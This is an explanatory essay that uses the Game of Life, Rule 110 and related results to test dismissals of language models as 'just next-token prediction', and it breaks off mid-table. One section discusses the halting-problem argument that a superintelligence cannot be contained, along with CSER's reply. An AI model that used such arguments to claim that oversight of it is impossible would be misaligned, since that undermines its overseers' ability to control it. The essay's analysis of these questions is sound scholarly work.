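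The best argument that a fixed rule can keep producing new things relies on universality, the ability to run any program. It is easy to write a program that runs every possible program a few steps at a time, and a starting pattern in Life can carry it out. Given unlimited space and time, that pattern would eventually produce everything that any program can produce, so in one sense it would never run out of new kinds of structure. But nearly all of its output would be junk, and it is doubtful that an observer who had seen the earlier output would get steadily better at predicting the rest.

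Simple rules have therefore been shown to produce open-ended behavior only if that pattern counts. Nobody has shown that Life or Rule 110 can produce open-ended behavior whose output is also learnable, or produce it from an ordinary random start. The proven results about what these rules can compute are a better answer to a "nothing but" dismissal than the claim that the rules are endlessly inventive.

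## Can the behavior be foreseen from the rule?

Someone can know a system's rule perfectly and still not know what the system will do. We know the complete rule of Conway's Game of Life, but no procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out. This is a second kind of reply to people who call a language model "just next-token prediction", since they usually claim to know from that description alone what the model can't do. It doesn't show that a simple system has any particular ability.

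### Why no procedure decides every Life pattern

The proof starts from Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose such a program, called Checker, existed. Someone could then write a program, Contrary, that takes the text of a program and uses Checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever; if no, it stops. Given its own text, Contrary would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so Checker can't exist.

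Computers built in Life carry this result over to Life. *Emergence Explained* gives the argument for whether a run ever reaches a state that stays fixed or repeats. For dying out, the computer also has to clear itself away when it finishes. Conway and his co-authors described such a computer in *Winning Ways*, and Goucher's 0E0P metacell can erase itself and leave an empty grid. The argument then has four steps:

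1. Translate any program and its input into a Life pattern that runs the program and erases itself completely if the program stops.
2. The pattern dies out if the program stops, and survives if it doesn't.
3. A procedure that could decide the fate of every Life pattern could therefore decide whether any program stops.
4. No procedure can do that, so no procedure decides the fate of every Life pattern.

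Mathematicians call a question like this undecidable. If a pattern dies out, running it for long enough will show that, but it is hard to know when to stop waiting if the pattern is still alive. Wolfram Science illustrates this with a one-row automaton whose cells have four states. One pattern dies out after 36 steps and another after 1,017, but the fate of two others is still unclear after a million. No formula can use the size of a Life pattern to calculate how long to wait before concluding that it will never die out, because running the pattern for that long would settle an undecidable question.

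Salo and Törmä (2023) proved in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* that no procedure can decide, for every endlessly repeating configuration, whether it has a predecessor, meaning a configuration that leads to it in one step. One of their examples repeats every 6,210 cells in one direction and every 37,800 in the other. It has predecessors, but none of them repeats in this way.

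### What people can still decide

The theorem shows that no single procedure works for every pattern, but many patterns are easy to predict. Gardner (1970) notes in *The Game of Life, Part I* that a single live cell or any pair vanishes at the first step. Gosper's glider gun never dies out, because it keeps returning to its original state.

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to almost any question about what a program does. No procedure can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it squares its input, but *More Really is Different* (2008) adds that it may be possible to tell for specific machines. *Game of Life on Graphs* (2021) points out that a pattern's fate on a finite grid can always be settled by running it until it dies or repeats, although this may take exponentially many steps.

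Mathematicians can also prove things about Life that no simulation could establish. Some patterns can appear after any number of generations, given the right start. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) found a pattern of this kind that loses the property when combined with a copy of itself turned by 90 degrees. No configuration containing both can occur arbitrarily late, however far apart they are.

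Their proof works backwards in time. If the pattern is present now, it must also have been there two generations ago, and two generations before that. The pattern also forces a vertical strip of cells to have fixed values, and the strip gets four rows longer at each end with every four generations further back. The rotated copy forces a horizontal strip in the same way. Far enough back, the two strips would cross and require one cell to be both live and dead. A computer checked two local steps of the argument, and the rest is ordinary mathematics.

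### Wolfram's conjectures

For some automata, a cell's future state can be found without running every step. In Rule 90, a cell becomes live if exactly one of its two neighbors was live one step earlier. A similar rule holds across any number of steps that is a power of two. For example, a cell is live after 1,024 steps if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was live at the start. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so a cell's state after a million steps can be found by checking whether an odd number of 128 particular cells in the starting row are live. Running the rule step by step would take about a trillion cell updates.

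Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut for predicting its behavior, so that finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as running it that long. He derives this from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all systems whose behavior isn't obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computers. If a predictor is no more sophisticated than the system, there is no reason to expect it to find the answer faster.

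The principle also implies that most systems that look complex are universal. Wolfram admits in *A New Kind of Science* that only a few are known for certain to be universal. He gives some evidence that Rule 30 is universal but no proof.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No procedure decides whether every Life pattern dies out | Proved |
| Rule 110 is universal | Proved |
| Rule 30 is universal | Conjectured |
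| Most class 3 and class 4 automata are irreducible | Conjectured from numerical experiments |
| Most systems whose behavior looks complex are universal | Conjectured |

Undecidability concerns what happens in the unlimited long run, while irreducibility, which is often confused with it, concerns the work needed to reach a given step. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) claims that for some starting patterns in Life the only way to know step 1,000 is to go through the 999 steps before it. No one has proved a claim that strong. The closest result for Rule 110 comes from Neary and Woods, who showed that if many processors working together could predict it dramatically faster than by running it, they could speed up every efficient computation in the same way, which most computer scientists doubt.

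The definition is also loose, because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer, as the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld note in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They also found a modest shortcut for Rule 110. A table for calculating 21 steps at once needs only about 3% of its possible entries, because most combinations of cells never occur after the first 21 steps. This reduces the computation needed, but the automaton still has to be run.

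### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a fact about a system weakly emergent if it follows from the system's rule and starting state, but people can derive it only by simulating the system. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he describes this as an "innocent" form of emergence because it adds nothing mysterious to the rule.

In Conway's Game of Life, the R-pentomino takes 1,103 generations to settle. The rule and the five starting cells determine that number, but nobody seems to know how to get it without running the pattern. By contrast, four generations of simulation are enough to show that a glider will keep moving across an empty grid forever, because by then it has regained its original shape one cell away diagonally. Some philosophers would therefore treat emergence as a matter of degree, measured by how much simulation a fact requires.

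A sceptic is right that the Game of Life only applies a rule about neighbors, but that doesn't make the results obvious or mean that anyone has worked them out.

If Rule 30 has no shortcut, Bedau's definition would count the exact sequence of 0s and 1s in its random-looking output as emergent, although the sequence has no interesting structure. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* revises the definition to exclude such cases. *Setting the Demons Loose* goes further and argues that irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. It is also hard to be sure that a fact can be derived only by simulation, because someone might later find a shortcut.

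### Predicting less detail

It may be possible to predict an automaton without following every cell, just as forecasters predict the weather without following every molecule of air. Coarse-graining replaces blocks of cells with a few summary variables that follow their own rule. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld tried this on all 256 elementary rules, the family that includes Rule 110.

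They divide the row into blocks of *N* cells and choose a summary *P* that turns each block into one symbol. They then look for a coarse rule *g* that makes one step of the summary row match *N* steps of the original rule *f*:

P(*N* steps of *f* from any row) = one step of *g* from P(that row)

This must hold exactly for every starting row. If two rows have the same summary now but different summaries *N* steps later, no coarse rule exists for that *P*, and they have to try another.

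Rule 146 is a good example because its behavior looks random. A cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbors are 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. We can group the cells into blocks of three and count a block as 1 only if it is 111. In the following run, every cell outside the part shown starts at 0.

```
          Rule 146                  summary
step 0    010 111 111 111 001      0 1 1 1 0
step 1    100 011 111 110 110
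step 2    010 101 111 100 000
step 3    000 000 111 010 000      0 0 1 0 0
```

The summary always follows Rule 128, in which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbors were 1. Checking the possible combinations shows that Rule 146 produces three 1s in a row only if the five cells above them were all 1. Those five require seven 1s a step earlier, and those seven require nine. A block is therefore 111 after three steps only if its own three cells and the three on each side were all 1 at the start.

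We can calculate any later state of Rule 128 directly from its starting state, without running the steps in between. Each step of Rule 128 summarizes three steps of Rule 146, treating each block of three cells as one cell. After 300 steps of Rule 146, a block is therefore 111 only if it and the 100 blocks on each side of it were all 111 at the start. The summary accurately predicts how solid stretches of 1s shrink, but it does not predict the random-looking activity around them.

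Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, but the resulting rule wasn't always easier to predict. Rule 90, for example, turns into itself. They failed on the other 16, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants, such as mirror images. They suspect that searching with larger blocks would work on these too.

Rule 110 matters most here because it is known to be universal. It can be reduced to Rule 0, which turns every cell off, but only by a trick. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so that sequence can appear only in the starting row. If a block of five cells counts as 1 when it is 01010 and as 0 otherwise, every block after the starting row counts as 0. This prediction is always correct, but it only rules out 01010. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call the result trivial. *Prediction* (2010) leaves out this qualification when it reports that Rule 110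 becomes "relatively simple and predictable".

Their other summaries of Rule 110 keep much more information but are as hard to predict as the original. They had more success with a 14-state universal automaton that Albert and Culik designed. After they filled the unused entries in its rule table in a convenient way, grouping cells in pairs gave a four-state summary that never changes. This summary tracks only three kinds of persistent structure. A universal system can therefore have features that are easy to predict, although nobody has found a summary of Rule 110 that is both simple and informative.

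Even a stable large-scale fact can be hard to get from the rule. Suppose a fraction *p* of the cells in Life are live and that each cell's state is independent of its neighbors'. Counting the cases of two and three live neighbors gives the fraction at the next step:

28*p*³(1 − *p*)⁵(3 − *p*)

Repeating this calculation from any *p* between a quarter and a half leads to about 37%. Random patterns in Life actually settle at about 2.87%. The calculation fails because neighboring cells in Life are not independent. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) similarly reports that simple large-scale models predict Life well when fitted to simulation data, but a model derived from the rule does not.

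### Does undecidability make a superintelligence uncontrollable?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies Turing's result to the control of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. The proof assumes a checker, Harm(R, D), that always decides correctly whether program R will harm humans when it runs on input D. Another program, HaltHarm, takes any Turing machine and its input, runs the machine, and then carries out a harmful action. The machine is isolated from the outside world, so running it does no harm. HaltHarm therefore causes harm if and only if the machine stops, which means the checker could be used to decide whether any Turing machine stops. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

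To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it could run any program and that at least one of its available operations harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on the program being intelligent. The same argument, with "plays a song" in place of "harms humans", shows that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever play a song. Alfonseca and colleagues grant that nobody can prove a phone app won't start a nuclear war, and that people sensibly use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but the theorem doesn't settle that.

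*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), replies that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable, and researchers have formally verified much larger programs. CSER adds that developers could in principle build an advanced AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This is less reassuring for AI systems that already write and run their own code, though the programs they run are still particular ones.

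One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples now supports this reply. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before it stops. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 machines with five states were still unsettled. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, although no procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size.

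The result also depends on the definition of containment. In the 2021 paper, a control strategy must block harmful actions and allow everything else. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious strategy that blocks every program nobody has proved safe. Such a strategy might block nearly everything useful, which would be a serious practical problem but would not make containment impossible.

Language models in their basic form don't raise the halting problem. A model with fixed weights and a limit on output length always stops, so in principle someone could list its predictions for every prompt. In practice the list would be far too long to make, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens. Whether an output causes harm also depends on the people and machines that receive it. CSER accepts that complex programs can be hard to predict in practice and calls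 their unintended consequences "a great potential source of risk".

Much of the publicity went further than the theorem. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* does so in its title, and IMDEA Networks' *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* reports that researchers showed control "would not be possible". A theorem about all programs at once can't show that any particular AI would be impossible to control.

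People who dismiss an AI as "nothing but" a simple process also draw a confident conclusion about it without examining it. "It only predicts the next token" is a less complete description of a model than Life's rule is of Life, because it leaves out the weights, and even Life's complete rule isn't enough to tell us what every pattern will do. The dismissal is especially weak as reassurance, because that requires knowing that the model won't do something dangerous, which someone can only find out by studying or testing the model itself.

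## Which dismissals do the examples refute, and which do they leave standing?

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a system can't have some mental ability simply because its operations can be described in plainer terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. They illustrate it with a piano, which can produce harmony even though it can be described as a collection of hammers that strike strings. The fallacy's reasoning would also show that brains can't think, because brain activity can be described as neurons firing.

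A low-level description can rule out an ability, but only with evidence that nothing fitting the description could have it. Sometimes that evidence is a proof. Suppose a device reads a string of 0s and 1s and remembers only whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It can't tell whether a string has more 1s than 0s. Because 1 and 111 both contain an odd number of 1s, they leave the device in the same state. If 00 comes next, the device must give the same answer for 100 and 11100, although only 11100 has more 1s than 0s. "It only keeps track of odd and even" is therefore a good reason to say that the device can't compare the totals.

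In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, whose makers had stored a good reply to anything a person might say to it. Blockhead could talk as well as an adult human, but most philosophers agree that it wouldn't be intelligent, because it only looks up its answers. That objection counts against Blockhead because it describes the machine's method. People who say that a model "only predicts the next token" rarely offer an argument like that, and the phrase doesn't specify the model's method. A network that predicts tokens could be retrieving memorized text, working something out, or doing some of each.

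Millière and Buckner suggest first assuming that a language model is a Blockhead, then seeing whether the evidence overturns that assumption. They think it does, though they grant that models sometimes reproduce long stretches of their training text. In their view, researchers often can't determine what a model is capable of from its architecture and training objective, so they have to study trained models, including what happens inside them.

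### Which abilities the examples show

Life and Rule 110 can compute anything a computer can, Goucher's metacell copies itself on a grid whose rule doesn't provide for copying, and a colony of Argentine ants can settle on the shorter branch of a bridge without any ant comparing the two. The examples refute any claim that simple local parts can't do these things.

None of these systems predicts tokens, so a determined sceptic could still claim that a token predictor can't compute. Rule 110 refutes that claim too, with a small change. Take the ring of four cells from earlier and write out its rows one after another as a text:

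```
0001 0011 0111 11
```

If the rows of Rule 110 are written out one after another as a string of 0s and 1s, a program can predict each symbol after the first row using the rule's eight-entry table and the three cells above that symbol. When those cells are 111, for example, the next symbol is 0. A program that always predicts correctly, whatever the first row, is running Rule 110. With long enough rows and a suitable first row, it can carry out any calculation that a laptop can finish. So "it only predicts the next token" doesn't rule out any ability that comes down to computation, although a predictor of Rule 110 is no use for predicting English.

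A system that follows a simple rule can plan, since a chess program plans and Life can in principle run a chess program. But people who doubt that language models can plan usually mean that the models don't do it reliably. The examples don't refute that doubt, because no theorem about Life shows how often a particular system succeeds.

Consciousness is different because an existence proof needs an example people can verify. If someone built a pattern in Life that talked like a person, people would disagree about whether it was conscious, just as they do about chatbots. So the examples can't refute or support the claim that nothing of this kind is conscious.

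The dismissal "nothing that simple can be dangerous" is false, and cellular automata and ant colonies are hardly needed to show it. A biological virus is far simpler than any cell it infects and understands nothing, yet viruses have killed millions of people. Whether a given language model is dangerous depends on what it can do and what people have connected it to.

### The octopus, the parrot and the accumulating error

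The best-known critics of language models have better arguments than the "nothing but" slogans. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how one speaker will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the remaining islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

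Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the form of language and what a speaker uses it to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn that relation. This argument doesn't depend on the belief that simple processes give only simple results, so glider guns and ant trails have no bearing on it. The octopus in their thought experiment is assumed to be brilliant, and it fails because it has had access only to form.

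A reply to Bender and Koller has to show either that text carries more information about the world than they allow, or that meaning requires less than they think. Their argument is strongest against a model trained on text alone, but many current models also take in images or run code and get the results back.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, makes this dependence on the system explicit. He had written that a basic language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences, and readers took him to be dismissing language models in general. He rejects that reading and regrets the wording. His claim is about when the word "belief" is appropriate. People normally use it for creatures that can find things out and change what they say as a result. If you ask a simple chatbot whether a pot is full of water, it can't go and look. Shanahan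 thinks the word becomes more appropriate as developers add vision, the ability to retrieve web pages, and eventually a body. The examples from Life don't refute this argument either.

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that calling a model a parrot is different from calling it "just" a next-token predictor. Calling it a parrot means that it produces strings without knowing what they mean, which might be false of some token predictors and is true of actual parrots, which don't predict tokens. The 2021 paper also warned about biased training data and the environmental impact of large models, and those warnings would still apply if models understood language.

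Grzankowski and colleagues have their own argument against "just", which is that developers gave language models a new function by training them further to answer questions and give advice. They compare the models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy when the manufacturer added colors and molds after children started playing with it. WD-40, by contrast, is still a water displacer that happens to lubricate, because the company never seems to have redesigned the basic product for use as a lubricant. The argument seems right about what the models are for, but it doesn't show how well they do it, since a product can have a function and be bad at it.

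*Stochastic Parrots* and the octopus both concern understanding, a word people use for at least two things. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with substantial "functional understanding" in limited domains, meaning that they can apply what they have learned systematically and reason in several steps, but denies them the experiential understanding of a creature that has a body and keeps learning. It also describes the dismissal as the mirror image of treating a chatbot as a person. People who infer a mind from fluent text, or the absence of one from next-token prediction, have skipped finding out what the system can do.

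The AI researcher Yann LeCun has a more mathematical objection, which he presented in talks in 2023. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and that the model can never get back on course. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*

With a 1% error rate per token, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance. If the assumptions behind this calculation are right, any system that works this way will almost always fail at long plans, however good its individual steps are.

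The argument's weak point is its assumption that errors are permanent. If a system catches and repairs 99 out of every 100 errors, the chance of producing 500 tokens without a lasting error rises to about 95%. The examples help a little here. One misplaced glider can ruin Cook's construction in Rule 110, but an ant colony usually finds the short branch even though many ants get lost, so unreliable steps can still produce a reliable result. But a language model isn't an ant colony, so people have to measure how well it recovers from its own mistakes.

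### Where the structure comes from

The most serious objection to comparing a language model to Life is that their complexity comes from different sources. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as a body of fluid, structure comes from the interactions of many simple, nearly identical parts. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains and economies, the parts have taken in structure from a complicated environment. Language models belong in the second group, because training adjusts every weight to fit an enormous amount of human writing.

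A glider depends only on the automaton's rule, but a language model's output also depends heavily on what people wrote. Grzankowski and his colleagues imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that fact alone can't explain why the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't tell you how to whisk an egg.

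Krakauer and colleagues group ants with language models, listing trail-laying, flocking birds and the visual system among their knowledge-in examples.

Computers built in Life are harder to place, because most of what makes Rendell's Turing machine interesting is knowledge he put in. The knowledge-in objection is very strong if we compare a language model to a random soup in Life, but weaker if we compare it to Rendell's machine, because the model and the machine both contain a great deal of structure from outside.

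The fact that simple rules produce gliders is a poor argument that simple arithmetic can produce minds, because most of a model's structure doesn't come from the arithmetic. Krakauer and his co-authors go further and say that the more information about the world language already contains, the less surprising a model's abilities become, and the weaker the case for calling them emergent. If training has in effect programmed an ability into the network, they see no reason to call it emergent.

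But this also counts against the dismissal, because it leaves out the weights, which hold what the model took from the text. A student who learned chemistry from a textbook still knows chemistry, and a model's ability likewise doesn't disappear because somebody can explain where it came from.

The three researchers are sceptical about intelligence for another reason. They reserve the word for doing "more with less", as when a physicist applies the inverse square law to gravity, light and sound. By that standard a calculator isn't intelligent, despite its impressive abilities, because it can't draw analogies between its functions or adapt one of them to a new purpose. They think that language models have at best shown emergent capability, and that emergent intelligence is unproven. They also expect many of the models' capabilities to exceed ours, as calculators have long exceeded our arithmetic.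 On their definition, a system could outperform people at many tasks and still not count as intelligent, so their scepticism about intelligence doesn't show that the system is harmless.

### Is a language model like a pattern in Life?

The usual way to map Life onto a language model goes like this:

| Game of Life | Language model |
|---|---|
| The rule | The architecture, a fixed series of arithmetic operations |
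| The starting pattern | The weights and the prompt |
| One generation | One run of the network, which adds a token |

The mapping captures one important fact, that behavior depends on the pattern as well as the rule. If you keep a network's architecture but replace its weights with random numbers, its predictions are no better than chance. The pattern is also far larger than the rule, since Millière and Buckner say language models have between ten billion and a trillion weights.

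The comparison between Life and a language model is weaker in other respects. Life overwrites its starting pattern as it runs, whereas a model's weights stay the same while it generates text. Rendell's Turing machine is a closer match than Life as a whole because its instruction table stays fixed, like the weights, while its tape changes, like the text.

Life is also local, in that each cell responds only to its eight neighbors, but most language models are not. They use an architecture called the transformer, whose self-attention mechanism lets the network use information from any earlier token in its input. In the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the network can connect "it" directly to "trophy". Life's grid is also unlimited, but a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. And Life is deterministic, while chatbots usually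 pick each token partly at random.

You can also count the weights as part of the rule, leaving only the prompt as the starting pattern. This is just as reasonable, since the weights are fixed and the prompt changes from one conversation to the next. But the rule then contains billions of numbers, so it is no longer simple. The dismissal holds only if the description is both simple and complete, and a rule without the weights leaves out most of what determines the behavior.

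The biggest difference between the Life computers and a language model is how people know what each one does. Rendell can explain what every part of his machine is for because he put it there. Nobody chose a language model's weights individually, and nobody can determine its abilities by inspecting them. The Life computers are therefore not evidence of what a language model can do.

### A neural network made of goats

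In May 2026 Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, used the same kind of construction to argue against attributing human traits to language models. His paper, *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, describes a small neural network that he built and trained inside the 1999 strategy game.

The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats* explains that a goat standing on grass means 0 and a goat standing on a bridge means 1. De Wynter uses the game's map editor to build logic gates that move the goats, and ice ramps delay some goats so that the signals don't get mixed up. His basic part is the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. Every other logic circuit can be built from NAND gates, as it can from glider collisions.

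The finished network has two XNOR gates, which give 1 when their two inputs are the same, and one AND gate. Each XNOR gate compares an input to a weight, and the AND gate combines the results. There are only four possible settings of the weights:

| Weights | The output is 1 only when the inputs are |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

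De Wynter trained the network to compute AND, which produced the weights in the top row. The network is about as small as a neural network can get, but as in a large one, the gates never change and the weights determine which function they compute.

He also proves that an idealized version of the game is Turing-complete, so in principle it could run a full language model. He says Lego or the inhabitants of Greater Boston could do the same. The Decoder describes 667,000 people texting each other the steps of the calculation and together producing the same answers as the chatbot. Yet hardly anyone would say that Boston felt fear because a few of those answers sounded frightened. De Wynter concludes that much of what makes a chatbot seem human is its presentation, such as quick replies and the familiar chat window.

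De Wynter criticizes the evidence about human-like traits in models, and he states in his abstract that he isn't arguing for or against their existence. He looked at 315 AI papers from mid-2024 to mid-2026 and found that 57% of them assumed such traits from the start. Of the 47 that set out to study the traits, 77% concluded that models have them. He argues that a researcher who assumes a model has a trait and then gets a positive result has reasoned in a circle, and that after a negative result, nobody can tell whether the assumption or the experiment was wrong. He recommends reporting what a model does under stated conditions without treating it as evidence for or against an inner trait.

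This is good advice for a study that assumes a model can feel fear and then counts frightened sentences as proof, but it seems too strict as a general rule. Researchers often assume something, work out a result that would be unlikely if the assumption were false, and then look for that result. A negative result is ambiguous in every science, and the usual remedy is to run more experiments that change one thing at a time. The 77% doesn't prove bias either, because we would also expect it if most of the traits studied were real.

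Some of the coverage claimed more than de Wynter does. 404 Media's *If AI Is Sentient Then So Is 'Age of Empires II'* says he built the network to prove a point about whether the game is conscious. But in the quotation at the top of the article, the aim is to show that "we anthropomorphise too readily", which is a claim about people. Windows Central's *I read this Age of Empires II essay on human attributes* wrongly calls the result a heavy blow to researchers who think human-level AI is near. A proof that goats could run a language model is not evidence of how capable the model is.

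Both sides can use a construction like this, since both can accept that if a language model has some property Y because of the computation it performs, then goats that perform the same computation have Y too. Game of Life enthusiasts build a computer out of gliders and conclude that simple parts can do more than people think, whereas De Wynter builds a network out of goats and concludes that people should be slower to see a mind in a machine.

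Nobody objects to saying that the goats can add, but when Y is fear, some people are so sure that goats in a maze can't jointly feel it that they reject the idea for the language model as well. Others start from the model. In the comments on Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026), a reader named Ken argues that if Claude is conscious in a data center, it would still be conscious running on Rule 110, however slowly. Both arguments are valid, and the construction gives no reason to prefer one. Which one you find convincing depends on what you already believed about the goats or about Claude.

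A third option is to reject the statement and hold that consciousness depends on what a system is made of. The sceptic may have to take this option. If a computer could simulate a human brain, then goats could too, so anyone who reasons from "the goats feel nothing" to "the model feels nothing" would have to conclude that people feel nothing either, unless brains have something that no simulation has. They may, but that claim needs its own argument, and building things in a video game doesn't provide one.

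A system's danger, unlike its ability to add, depends on what it is made of. A language model made of goats might take longer than a human lifetime to write a sentence, so it could hardly threaten anyone, even if the same model in a data center could.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar argument in *The Atlantic* in June 2026. In a passage quoted by Language Log, he says that being open to the idea that language models are conscious is like being open to the idea that every Word document containing a conversation holds several dormant minds, which wake up whenever someone opens the file. He is right that we don't need a full theory of consciousness to be confident that some things lack it. But a language model computes what comes next in a conversation, while Word only stores and displays it. People who think models might be conscious usually think so because of that computation,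 so they have little reason to accept the comparison.

These constructions can also have nothing to do with minds. *Turing Completeness and Sid Meier's Civilization* (2021) presents universal Turing machines inside three other strategy games and concludes that, with unlimited turns and an unlimited map, some questions about the games are undecidable.

### Hofstadter and Dennett on language models

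Hofstadter, who invented the talking ant colony in "Ant Fugue", has always held that minds emerge from trillions of tiny processes in the brain. But in June 2022, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, he denied that there was any thinking behind the fluent text of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released two years earlier. He and a colleague had asked it absurd questions. According to its answers, the record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes, and someone had transported the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt for the second time in October 2016. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless" because he thought it was unaware of its own ignorance.

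Hofstadter didn't commit the redescription fallacy, because he accepted that simple processes can add up to a mind and then looked at how one particular system behaved, as Millière and Buckner ask critics to do. But his test was weak. In the discussion of *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, one commenter points out that GPT-3 could say "I don't know", or "yo be real", if the prompt told it to. Another doubted part of this explanation, since people write "I don't know" on the internet all the time. Still, a model that can reject nonsense when prompted to is doing more internally than Hofstadter's examples suggested.

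A year later, in Amy Jo Kim's 2023 podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, Hofstadter called it "misleading and misled" to say that everything these systems produce is inherently meaningless. He explained his change of view with a program he had written in the 1960s, which strung random words together in grammatical sentences. Its words didn't track anything in the world, so they had no meaning for the program. But if a system uses symbols consistently, over a long time, in a way that matches real things, he thinks we should say the symbols mean something. He thought the newer chatbots were doing this a great deal of the time. He said that if there is meaning, there are ideas, and with ideas come thinking and then some degree of consciousness. He described this as a slippery slope and said nobody knows how far down it we are.

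He knew the chatbots still made ridiculous mistakes. ChatGPT had recently "proved" that 3*n* + 1 is odd for every whole number *n*, which is false for *n* = 1. But such mistakes were becoming rarer.

The architecture surprised Hofstadter most. In a passage quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he says he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He had spent his career arguing that a self depends on loops, in which a system represents and responds to itself. Although he famously defended the idea that minds emerge from simple parts, he had believed that a certain kind of simple part wasn't enough, and he had to reconsider. (A chatbot does have one loop, because each token it produces goes back into its input.) His change of mind may have been less sudden than it looked, since according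 to the forum post he had been voicing similar worries in private since at least 2014.

Hofstadter still doesn't believe that chatbots are conscious. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Marcus prints a more recent letter from Hofstadter to someone who thought they had found a conscious one. Hofstadter wrote that he had received dozens of similar emails, full of excited talk about recursion, and that the chatbots' passages all sounded to him like recycled science fiction about conscious robots. This is compatible with what he said in 2023, since a system can use many words meaningfully and still be only repeating stories from its training when it says "I am conscious".

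Dennett, who used the Game of Life to explain how computers could be intelligent, had a view of belief, the intentional stance, that suits language models unusually well. We treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals when this is the best way to predict what it will do, as when we expect a chess program to protect its queen. Shanahan points out that saying ChatGPT "thinks" you wrote a certain paper is much easier than describing how its weights make it likely to produce one string after another. But he wouldn't conclude that a simple chatbot has beliefs in the full sense.

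Inframethodology's *The Automatic C* (2022) reports that the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby found that even experts could mistake GPT-3's imitations of Dennett for his own writing. In *The Atlantic* in May 2023, Dennett called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and argued that the companies that make them should face penalties as harsh as those for counterfeiting money. His warning didn't depend on whether the programs understood anything, because they could fool people either way.

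## If a network could do a task, will training find the way?

A task is expressible for a network if some setting of the network's weights would perform it, whether or not training finds that setting. The network has learned the task if it can perform it after training. A language model gets its weights from training, not from a designer, so anyone who argues that a model does a task because some network could do it also needs evidence about training.

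Conway's Game of Life is a good place to look for evidence on whether training finds a solution that a network could carry out. Everyone agrees on the right answer, and a person can work out suitable weights on paper.

### One step of Life in 25 weights

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, wrote out a network with 25 weights that computes one step of Life. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same few weights at every cell of the grid. Like Life's rule, it looks only at a cell and its eight neighbors. Let *n* be the number of live neighbors, and let *c* be 1 if the cell is live and 0 if it is dead. The network computes two numbers:

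A = max(0, *n* + 0.1*c* − 3)

B = max(0, *n* + *c* − 2)

It then computes B − 10A, replaces any negative result with 0, and uses a last pair of weights to push the answer very close to 0 or 1. B detects whether enough cells are live, and subtracting 10A heavily penalizes crowding.

| Cell now | Live neighbors | A | B | B − 10A | Next state |
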